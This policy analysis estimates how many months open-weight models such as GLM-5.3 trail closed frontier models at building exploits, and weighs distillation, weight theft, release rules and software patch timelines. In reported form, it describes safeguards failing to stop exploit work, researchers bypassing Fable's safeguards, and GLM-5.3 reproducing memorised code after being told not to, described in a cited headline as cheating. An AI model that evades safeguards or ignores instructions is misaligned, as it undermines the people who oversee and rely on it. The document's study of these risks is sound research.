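GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. According to Axios, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag on that test, but it trailed both on ExploitBench.

The American testers at CAISI published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that they called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months. CAISI had found the same lag for GLM-5.2, even though the April jump came between the two. AISI had worried that followers might need longer to copy the jump,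 but that did not happen, at least with this model.

Anthropic made the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If the attempts were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between two equally good models, so the 1.5-point gap is little evidence that Mythos Preview is better. The lag on this test is then the time between the models, which is a little over four months between their announcements and nearly five months from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

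Anthropic has a commercial interest in how customers and governments see GLM-5.3. Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and that cheap open models of this quality could destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins. A finding that such a model is dangerous helps Anthropic sell a safer, more expensive one and supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But testers with no model to sell broadly agree with Anthropic about how capable GLM-5.3 is. CAISI puts the lag at four months, which is, if anything, shorter than Anthropic's estimate. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was better at building exploits than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

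As with the earlier Chinese models, safeguards did little to stop the testers' work on exploits.

GLM-5.3 is also much smaller than Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has 320 billion parameters, so with the same compression it would fill about six gaming graphics cards, compared with 47 for Kimi K3. That is still beyond most households but within reach of a determined amateur, so the delay between a model's release for download and its use on home computers may be shorter for hacking than it looked for general ability.

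### How one model can have several lags

GLM-5.3 trails by four to five months at building exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on Epoch AI's hacking index, where the same model's score matched the closed frontier's from six to seven months earlier. Both estimates can be right, and the reasons they differ affect how a regulator should use them.

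#### Different tasks

Building an exploit for a known flaw is one part of an attack. The security firm Irregular tested the whole process with 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Models had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the attacks at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, whose scenarios were not identical, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

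Irregular said GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is only at the beginning of that progression, it trails by about eight months on long attacks, and if it is further along, it trails by less. Either way, the pattern resembles AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed by less on single skills than on a full attack. A company that makes software should plan around the shorter lag, because a skilled person could use an exploit for its product and carry out the rest of the attack themselves. The longer lag is more realistic for a small organisation that fears a fully automatic break-in by an unskilled attacker.

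An index such as Epoch AI's combines several hacking benchmarks into one number, so a model that is very good at exploits but poor at long attacks will get a middling score.

#### Different dates

As with general ability, a lag depends on the date it is counted to. Barry published the finding in mid-October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, when Mythos Preview appeared. On that reading, Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's count both imply that GLM-5.3 had matched the same closed model, and most of the difference between their lags is the time since August, during which the open frontier had not advanced.

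But if we count the six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release, we reach January or February, before the April jump. In that case the two results conflict, and the most likely explanation is that the index gives weight to abilities in which GLM-5.3 is weaker.

The start date is just as unsettled. If the count starts on 24 February, when Anthropic's employees could already use Mythos Preview, the lag until the release of GLM-5.3's weights is about six months.

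#### Different numbers of attempts

Suppose a model builds a working exploit in a share p of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, GLM-5.3's 12% chance of success rises to 32% after three attempts and 72% after ten. A benchmark that gives each model one try can therefore rank the same two models quite differently from one that keeps the best of three. The best result is what matters for an attacker who has time to keep trying. The calculation overstates the benefit of retrying if some flaws are beyond the model however many attempts it makes.

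#### Different settings

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reported that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, against 2.80 for GLM-5.2. In 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks an exploit, so whatever it had written earned no points.

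The institute then changed three settings, mostly affecting whether the test feeds a model's earlier reasoning back to it. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program does next, on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679 at list prices and took 74 hours of running time.

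Other organisations have run the same benchmark on the same models, and their scores vary more than a reader would guess from a single result.

| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | 21% | 52% |
| CAISI, July | 21% | |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | |
| Z.ai | | about 54% |
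| CAISI, September (best of three attempts) | | about 61% |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61%, higher than the 57% it gave Mythos Preview in July, although the best-of-three rule may favour GLM-5.3 in that comparison. The table also shows how quickly a statement about the lag goes out of date. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit-building to open models was limited. It published the results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October.

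Such errors usually make a follower look weaker than it is, because a test can miss an ability the model has but rarely shows one it lacks. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their full abilities. Attackers can change the settings as often as they like, and the Japanese institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks it.

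#### Memory

Public tests such as ExploitBench can also make a follower look too strong. As the Japanese institute pointed out, a model may have seen the published fixes, analyses or exploits in training. A follower is trained later than the leader, so more of this material may be in its training data. The lag measured on these tests could therefore be shorter than the lag on flaws that nobody has found yet.

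Irregular tested for such memory directly by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the code from memory, which gave it a clue or helped confirm what it had found. In other tests, it repeatedly reproduced memorised code after being told not to. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. It would cancel out if both kinds of model had memorised the code equally well.

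A model that exploits known flaws from memory can still do harm, because the delay in applying patches leaves many organisations exposed. The Japanese institute also cautioned that it tested V8 on its own, without the protections that surround it in a real browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) later showed that GLM-5.3 could attack actual releases of Firefox.

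### Biology

Nobody has published a follower lag for biology comparable to the ones for hacking. AISI's July analysis covered only hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions from it about other capabilities.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would therefore look as dangerous as one with an expert's knowledge. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. These results are evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards and do not show how far its knowledge of biology trails the frontier.

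CAISI's science benchmarks test knowledge, but they are too broad and too easy to show how far followers trail on biology. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, GPT-5.5 79% and Mythos Preview 83%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the test barely separates GLM-5.2, a June model, from the best April models. A correct answer to an olympiad problem also doesn't show that a model could help a novice through months of laboratory work, which is the ability that worries governments.

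The dates when closed developers strengthened their own safeguards give a rough starting point for measuring the lag. Anthropic first applied stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with a basic technical background. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies described the step as a precaution, and neither had shown that its model gave novices decisive help, so these dates mark when serious concern about the capability began, not when the capability was proven.

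If biology followed the general lag of three to ten months, an open-weight model as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have appeared between August 2025 and March 2026. CAISI's overall comparison fits this, since it placed GLM-5.2, from June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Opus 4. On this estimate, the adaptation buffer that began with Anthropic's precaution has already ended. But the lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the general average. Much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, so a model with good general ability may pick it up without special training. However, developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and practical laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

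Without a figure, people fall back on their general views about openness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives two. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that an open system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risks, calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both men are talking mainly about hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws. Delangue's argument is harder to apply to biology, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't also give hospitals a vaccine against it.

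A government institute could measure the missing lag between closed and open models in biology without publishing anything dangerous. It would need to run the same confidential test of practical biological help on each leading closed and open model as it appears, with refusals removed and answers graded for accuracy. It would then publish only the dates on which closed and open models reached the same level. AISI did much the same for hacking, using earlier results on 70 of its tasks to compare models released months apart.

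## How capabilities spread, and what rules on the first developer can change

Followers can reach a capability by waiting for training to get cheaper, copying published methods, training on answers from the first developer's model, doing more work on a model they already have, or stealing the first developer's weights. A rule on the first developer interferes with only some of these routes. How many months it delays followers depends on which route helps them most to catch up.

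### How followers catch up

#### Cheaper training

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues trace such falls to two trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for the ImageNet task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They write a model's performance p as

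$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which is why more developers can reach a given level each year (the *access effect*) while the biggest spenders still get there first (the *performance effect*).

Together, the two trends halve the cost of reaching a given performance about every six and a half months. A follower that can spend only a tenth as much as the leader would need 3.3 halvings to catch up, or about 22 months. Chinese developers are in roughly that position. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Yet most estimates put the best open models only three to ten months behind. The calculation is crude,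 because it applies trends from image recognition to language models and because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments rather than final training runs. But the difference is large enough to suggest that cheaper training only partly explains how quickly followers catch up.

No duty on the first developer can slow this route, because chips and algorithms improve whatever the leader does. Even if a rule closed every other route, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same capability in about two years on these figures.

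#### Published methods

A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and some used several times less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others know the goal is reachable and put more effort into it.

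Followers also learn from each other. GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek developed to let a model handle long texts with less computation. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes how Z.ai adapted it, along with a second method called IndexCache, so that GLM-5.2 could process five times as much text at once as GLM-5. A rule on American leaders would not affect this exchange.

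A rule requiring developers to keep their methods secret would add little, because leading developers have already stopped publishing most of them for commercial reasons. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

Disclosure rules can shorten the lag. When a developer reports publicly that its model can write exploits, hospitals are warned, but developers who are behind also learn that the ability is within reach. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Z.ai's founder promised an open model to rival it before the end of the year, and another Chinese company, 360 Technology, said it had built its own version of Mythos. Both companies might have tried without any disclosure. A confidential report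 to a government avoids the problem, but then most defenders learn nothing until the government passes the warning on.

#### Distillation

Followers can also train their models on the leading model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

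The accusations come from companies and a government with an interest in making them, and the public evidence varies. Anthropic described how it traced the accounts, for example by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. He gave no details of how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim. It also argued that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

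The dates make the claim about Kimi K3 hard to interpret. Fable was publicly available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about 18 days of access. By comparison, Anthropic says a campaign by Alibaba, another Chinese company, took six weeks to collect 28.8 million interactions. Either a short campaign is enough, or Fable contributed only a small part of what Kimi K3 can do.

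Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can probably cut the computation a follower needs several-fold. If the saving is fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget has only a 2.5-fold gap left to close, and its wait shrinks from 22 months to less than nine. A sixfold saving would shrink it to about five months. Distillation could therefore explain the lags researchers have measured, although this doesn't show that it does. Distillation works less well for small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

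A first-instance rule can slow this route more than any other, because a follower can't collect answers from a model it can't reach. But the rule has to cover every leader with a comparable model. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, anyone could buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The security company Graphistry later suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked for comment.

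#### More post-training

Developers usually build a language model by training a *base model* to predict huge amounts of text, then improving it in *post-training*, partly by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success (*reinforcement learning*). Z.ai states in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Z.ai made those gains in about two months.

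| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (869 exploit tasks, six hours each) | 39 solved | 130 solved |

These are Z.ai's own results. The company wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion. Compressed to the same degree, Flash would need about six gaming cards and the full model about thirteen.

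Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this kind of work explains Z.ai's progress better than distillation does. Reinforcement learning needs a large stock of practice tasks that a program can mark, and the equipment to run them at scale. A developer can't get either by copying another model's answers. He adds that American data companies now sell such tasks to Chinese laboratories, which may be buying many of the same ones American laboratories use.

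But the two explanations overlap. Anthropic reported that distillers used Claude to write practice tasks and grade other models' answers, both of which are part of post-training. Z.ai's statement therefore doesn't rule out help from other companies' models, though Z.ai was not one of the three developers Anthropic named in February.

If Lambert is right, a rule on the first developer can do little about this route, because the follower already has the base model and improves it on its own computers. The route can also end an adaptation buffer without warning. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June, so another group with enough skill and computing power could in principle have given it similar hacking ability without waiting for Z.ai.

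#### Theft of weights

A thief with the leader's weights needs neither a large training budget nor two months of extra work. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Theft doesn't always make a capability widely available, though. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep stolen weights secret, so the theft would end the buffer only for that service's targets. At the other extreme, somebody could post the weights online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA within a week of its release.

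Requiring the first developer to protect its weights can slow the spread of a capability through theft. Delaying release alone doesn't, because thieves can take the weights as soon as training ends, while the company is still testing the model. The longer the company delays release, the longer it has to guard a model that attackers cannot get any other way.

### What each duty does to the dates

A duty on the first developer can lengthen the adaptation buffer by bringing its start forward or by pushing its end back.

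| Duty | Start of the buffer | End of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice to a government | Earlier, if the government tells defenders before the developer announces the capability | Unchanged |
| Testing before release | Earlier, if testers find an ability that the developer missed | Later, if the release waits for the results and followers need the released model |
| Staged access | Earlier for the selected defenders | Later, if it keeps the model from distillers and attackers |
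| Protection of weights | Unchanged | Later, if someone would otherwise have stolen and spread them |
| Incident reports | Earlier, if the incident reveals an unknown ability | Usually unchanged |

Notice is the most dependable of these because it works whatever route followers take, but its benefit depends on what the recipient does with it. If a government learns of a capability in January and tells nobody until the developer announces it in March, only the government gets two extra months to prepare.

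Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, but they can still help. If attackers find a way past a closed model's safeguards a month after release, a quick report lets the developer fix the weakness and lets other companies check whether the same method works on their models.

#### Laws and voluntary frameworks

The main laws adopted in 2025 focus on the start of the buffer. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They also had to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. The largest developers had to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal a capability before release, though if they are quarterly, the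 information might be up to three months old.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, set a shorter limit of 72 hours for incident reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send regulators a report on each of their most advanced models by the time it goes on the market. They also agree to protect the models' weights and to report serious incidents, including theft of the weights, within days.

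None of these texts, as adopted, sets a minimum number of months between finding a dangerous ability and releasing the model. They therefore affect when the buffer ends mainly through the EU code's protection of model weights, and through any release a company postpones because of what it has to report.

The rules also differ in whether they bind followers. SB 53 applied its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so Z.ai would have been exempt from those duties in 2026 even if California could enforce its laws in Beijing. The EU's rules do cover followers, because they apply to any sufficiently powerful model on the European market, including open-weight ones. But a criminal can download open weights whether or not the developer sells in Europe.

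In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by 26 June one developer had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The company called this a short-term step and expected to broaden access within weeks. The order also created a clearinghouse through which agencies handle vulnerabilities. The arrangement can therefore start the buffer earlier and may push back its end by a few weeks. Like SB 53's heaviest duties, it does not cover the followers. The Next Web reported that it covered certain closed models but, so far, no open ones.

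### What a two-month delay buys

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in its new model on 1 January, and a follower needs five months to match it. Without a rule, the developer announces and releases the model that day. The follower publishes an equally capable open-weight model on 1 June, so defenders have five months to prepare. Now suppose a rule delays the release until 1 March. The time defenders have then depends on whether the follower needs the released model to learn from, and on whether defenders find out about the ability before the release.

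| | Defenders learn on 1 January | Defenders learn on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| The follower learns from the released model and matches it on 1 August | 7 months | 5 months |
| The follower works independently and matches it on 1 June | 5 months | 3 months |

The rule gives defenders two extra months only if they are told early and the follower depends on the release. If the follower works independently and the developer says nothing until March, defenders have two months less than they would with no rule. A waiting period without a duty to give notice can therefore leave defenders worse off.

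Real followers are somewhere between the two rows. Let d be the share of the delay that passes through to the follower, from 0 for a fully independent one to 1 for one that can do nothing until the release. If defenders learn on 1 January, the buffer in months is

$$B = 5 + 2d$$

Nobody has measured d, but it is probably well below 1. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that it valued access to the latest model highly, but GLM-5.3's gains from post-training suggest that Z.ai depended less on any one release. A follower can also use the waiting time to distil the leader's previous model or a rival's current one. The rule would add one month if d were a half, and about two weeks if it were a quarter.

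### Whether rules shrink the lead

Opponents of such rules worry that they will slow the leader. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes a dilemma in which tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China accelerates, while looser ones raise the risk that someone releases a dangerous capability. The example above helps show when this objection is right.

A developer that holds back a finished model can keep working on the next one. If it delays a release by two months, a follower's model that would have appeared five months after the leader's appears three months after it instead. The public lead shrinks, but the follower hasn't progressed any faster, and the gap between what the two companies can do privately is unchanged.

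A rule that slows the research itself has a different effect. Suppose compliance takes up enough staff and computing that the developer finds the ability on 1 February instead of 1 January. An independent follower still arrives on 1 June, so defenders have four months instead of five even if the developer tells them at once. A dependent follower also arrives a month later, so defenders still have five months. The objection therefore applies to rules that slow research, and it is strongest where followers are independent. A delayed release also holds up independent followers the least.

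Safety work takes people away from other work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number working on its safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Pilz and colleagues accept that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. Writing a report for a regulator takes much less effort than building new safeguards, so the objection is weaker against duties to give notice than against demanding conditions for release.

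Delay can also reduce a developer's income, leaving it less money for its next model. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The Chinese laboratories use that time to keep improving their scores. So far, he writes, American companies have been able to wait because demand for their models is so strong. That could change if companies start improving their models with user data, since whoever releases first would then collect more of it.

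### How much developers do unasked

A mandatory two-month wait would not have delayed some of the most capable models of recent years, because their developers voluntarily waited longer than that. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026.

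Requiring early notice might have given the government a little more time. A rule requiring notice on the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview would have added at most the six weeks before the announcement. The gain would probably have been smaller, since Anthropic says it had already been working with American agencies on pre-release tests for nearly two years. After the events of June, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and access to their safeguards. A law that copied this promise would not give the government access any sooner, as long as Anthropic kept it.

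But these records come from companies that chose to be careful while business was good. Not every leading developer takes months. Lambert thinks SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, releases its models about as quickly as the Chinese laboratories do. If a company like that were the first to reach a dangerous ability, a required two-month wait with notice at the start could add close to two months of warning. Competition might also push the careful companies to shorten their tests, and a legal minimum would limit how far they could go. It is therefore hard to judge a rule's value from the record so far, because the rule would mainly matter for developers or in years that the record doesn't cover.

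### The order of June 2026

The US government restricted one leading AI developer in June 2026, and a developer behind it released a strong open-weight model within days. Some accounts treat the release as a response to the restriction.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

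Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said that the path to human-level AI "must never be enclosed by high walls", according to Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026). Z.ai opened the model to its subscribers at 5:21, and The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interprets the timing as a deliberate reply to the hour of the letter. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June.

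The order can't have led Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2, because the training took far more than a day. Z.ai built the model on its February model, GLM-5, and trained it specifically for long tasks such as research and debugging. The order might have changed the launch date, or only the slogan and the time of day, since a company with a finished model can easily adapt its publicity to the news.

GLM-5.2 also didn't replace what the order had withdrawn. In CAISI's tests, its hacking ability matched that of closed models from February and fell well short of Mythos Preview's. The order may still have helped Z.ai over time. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that American restrictions make open models more attractive, and a developer with more customers has more money to train its next model. But GLM-5.2 was also cheap and unusually good, so a rise in its use after June wouldn't show that the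 restrictions were the cause.

The episode is better evidence of how the order affected defenders. The selected defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. On 26 June the government let some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use it again, but when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working to restore access for its other partners. So for at least two weeks, an order meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries also kept it from people who had been using it to find flaws. Nobody could distil Fable during those weeks either, though followers still had the other American models.

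If Anthropic's tests are right, the order also came after the buffer had ended for the ability that prompted it. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could all produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, and that several less capable models could identify the other vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government may also have feared that the same method would unlock more abilities.

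The order showed how quickly a government can act on a single company, but its legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A rule that developers can't predict is a poor way to lengthen a buffer, because defenders can't plan around access that might disappear in an afternoon. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

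Even a clear legal process wouldn't show whether restricting the leading developers speeds up the ones behind them. A single release after a single order could be a reaction or a coincidence. Chinese developers were releasing strong models every few weeks that summer, so a release would have come soon after almost any American decision. To find out whether the order brought GLM-5.2 forward, an outsider would need to see Z.ai's launch schedule from before 12 June.

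## How long it takes to fix software

The time before followers catch up is useful only if defenders can finish something in it, which in computer security mostly means repairing software. A repair has five stages: someone finds a flaw, someone confirms that it is real, a developer writes a fix, the software's maker ships the fix, and the people who run the software install it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) lists nearly the same steps for the Chrome browser. Attackers can use the flaw until the fifth stage is complete. AI has greatly shortened the first three stages for makers with enough staff to use it, but it has done much less for the fifth, which depends on everyone who runs the software.

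### From a report to a release

Flaws can go unnoticed for years. In early 2026 Google used its Gemini models to search Chrome's code, and one of the flaws they found had been there for more than 13 years. By March, outside researchers had sent Google more reports about Chrome than in the whole of 2025.

Confirming a report used to take a Google employee 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. At 20 minutes each, a thousand reports would take one person about two months. Google now automates much of this work. Its system discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw, rates its severity and sends it to the right team. The company estimates that this saves hundreds of hours a month.

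Smaller projects can't always keep up. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs of reports forced cURL, a data-transfer tool included in many other products, to close its programme. They also forced the closure of HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software. For projects like these, AI may have made the second stage longer.

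Fixing has sped up too, at least at Google. AI models now propose fixes for most of the flaws in Chrome, pick the best one and write the tests, which can save weeks of a developer's time. A developer then reviews the result. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Nobody knows how many flaws are left, so the count is better evidence of how fast Google can fix flaws than of how safe Chrome has become.

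When a fix ships depends largely on the release calendar. In spring 2026, Mozilla released a major version of its Firefox browser every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller update in between. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, acknowledged that finished fixes sometimes waited weeks to ship and announced weekly smaller updates between major versions. Mozilla then planned to release major versions every two weeks from 1 September, according to it-daily's *Transition in September 2026*.

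Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) announced that major versions would come out every two weeks from September. By July, Google was trying out two security updates a week. Google estimates that it takes one to two days to confirm a flaw, fix it, and test and release the fix. Fixes for less serious flaws still take weeks to pass through Chrome's test versions.

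### Why a fix can expose the flaw

Once a fix is public, attackers can compare the program before and after the fix to work out what was wrong. They can then attack anyone who hasn't received the fix, which is why the patch gap is dangerous. Working backwards from a fix used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

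Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone. (An N-day is a flaw that is public but that some users haven't patched.) They gave the models 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built working exploits for two. The typical fix in this set was public for 19 days before the Firefox version containing it came out.

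The team also tested the models on 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, without access to the original source code. Mythos Preview again built eight complete exploits, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws but built no complete exploits. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. A company that installs low-rated patches last may therefore be delaying some that it should install sooner.

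These experiments make an attack look somewhat easier than it is. Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and ran Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, without the full browser's defences. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also still has to find targets and avoid detection.

In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested a model that anyone can download against complete versions of Firefox, which removed two of these objections. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, so that an attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest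 success took 12 hours. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests, so a newcomer would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The fix should make this kind of attack harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. That is some evidence that Chrome is better protected, but Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

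Firefox was already on its weekly schedule during the experiment. If a fix becomes public at a random moment and ships in the next scheduled release, the average wait with weekly releases is three and a half days. Only two in seven fixes would ship within the 48 hours that Epoch AI allowed the model, and one in fourteen within 12 hours. With two releases a week, those shares would double. An attacker who needs two days would be too late for four in seven fixes, but one who needs only 12 hours would still be ahead of six in seven.

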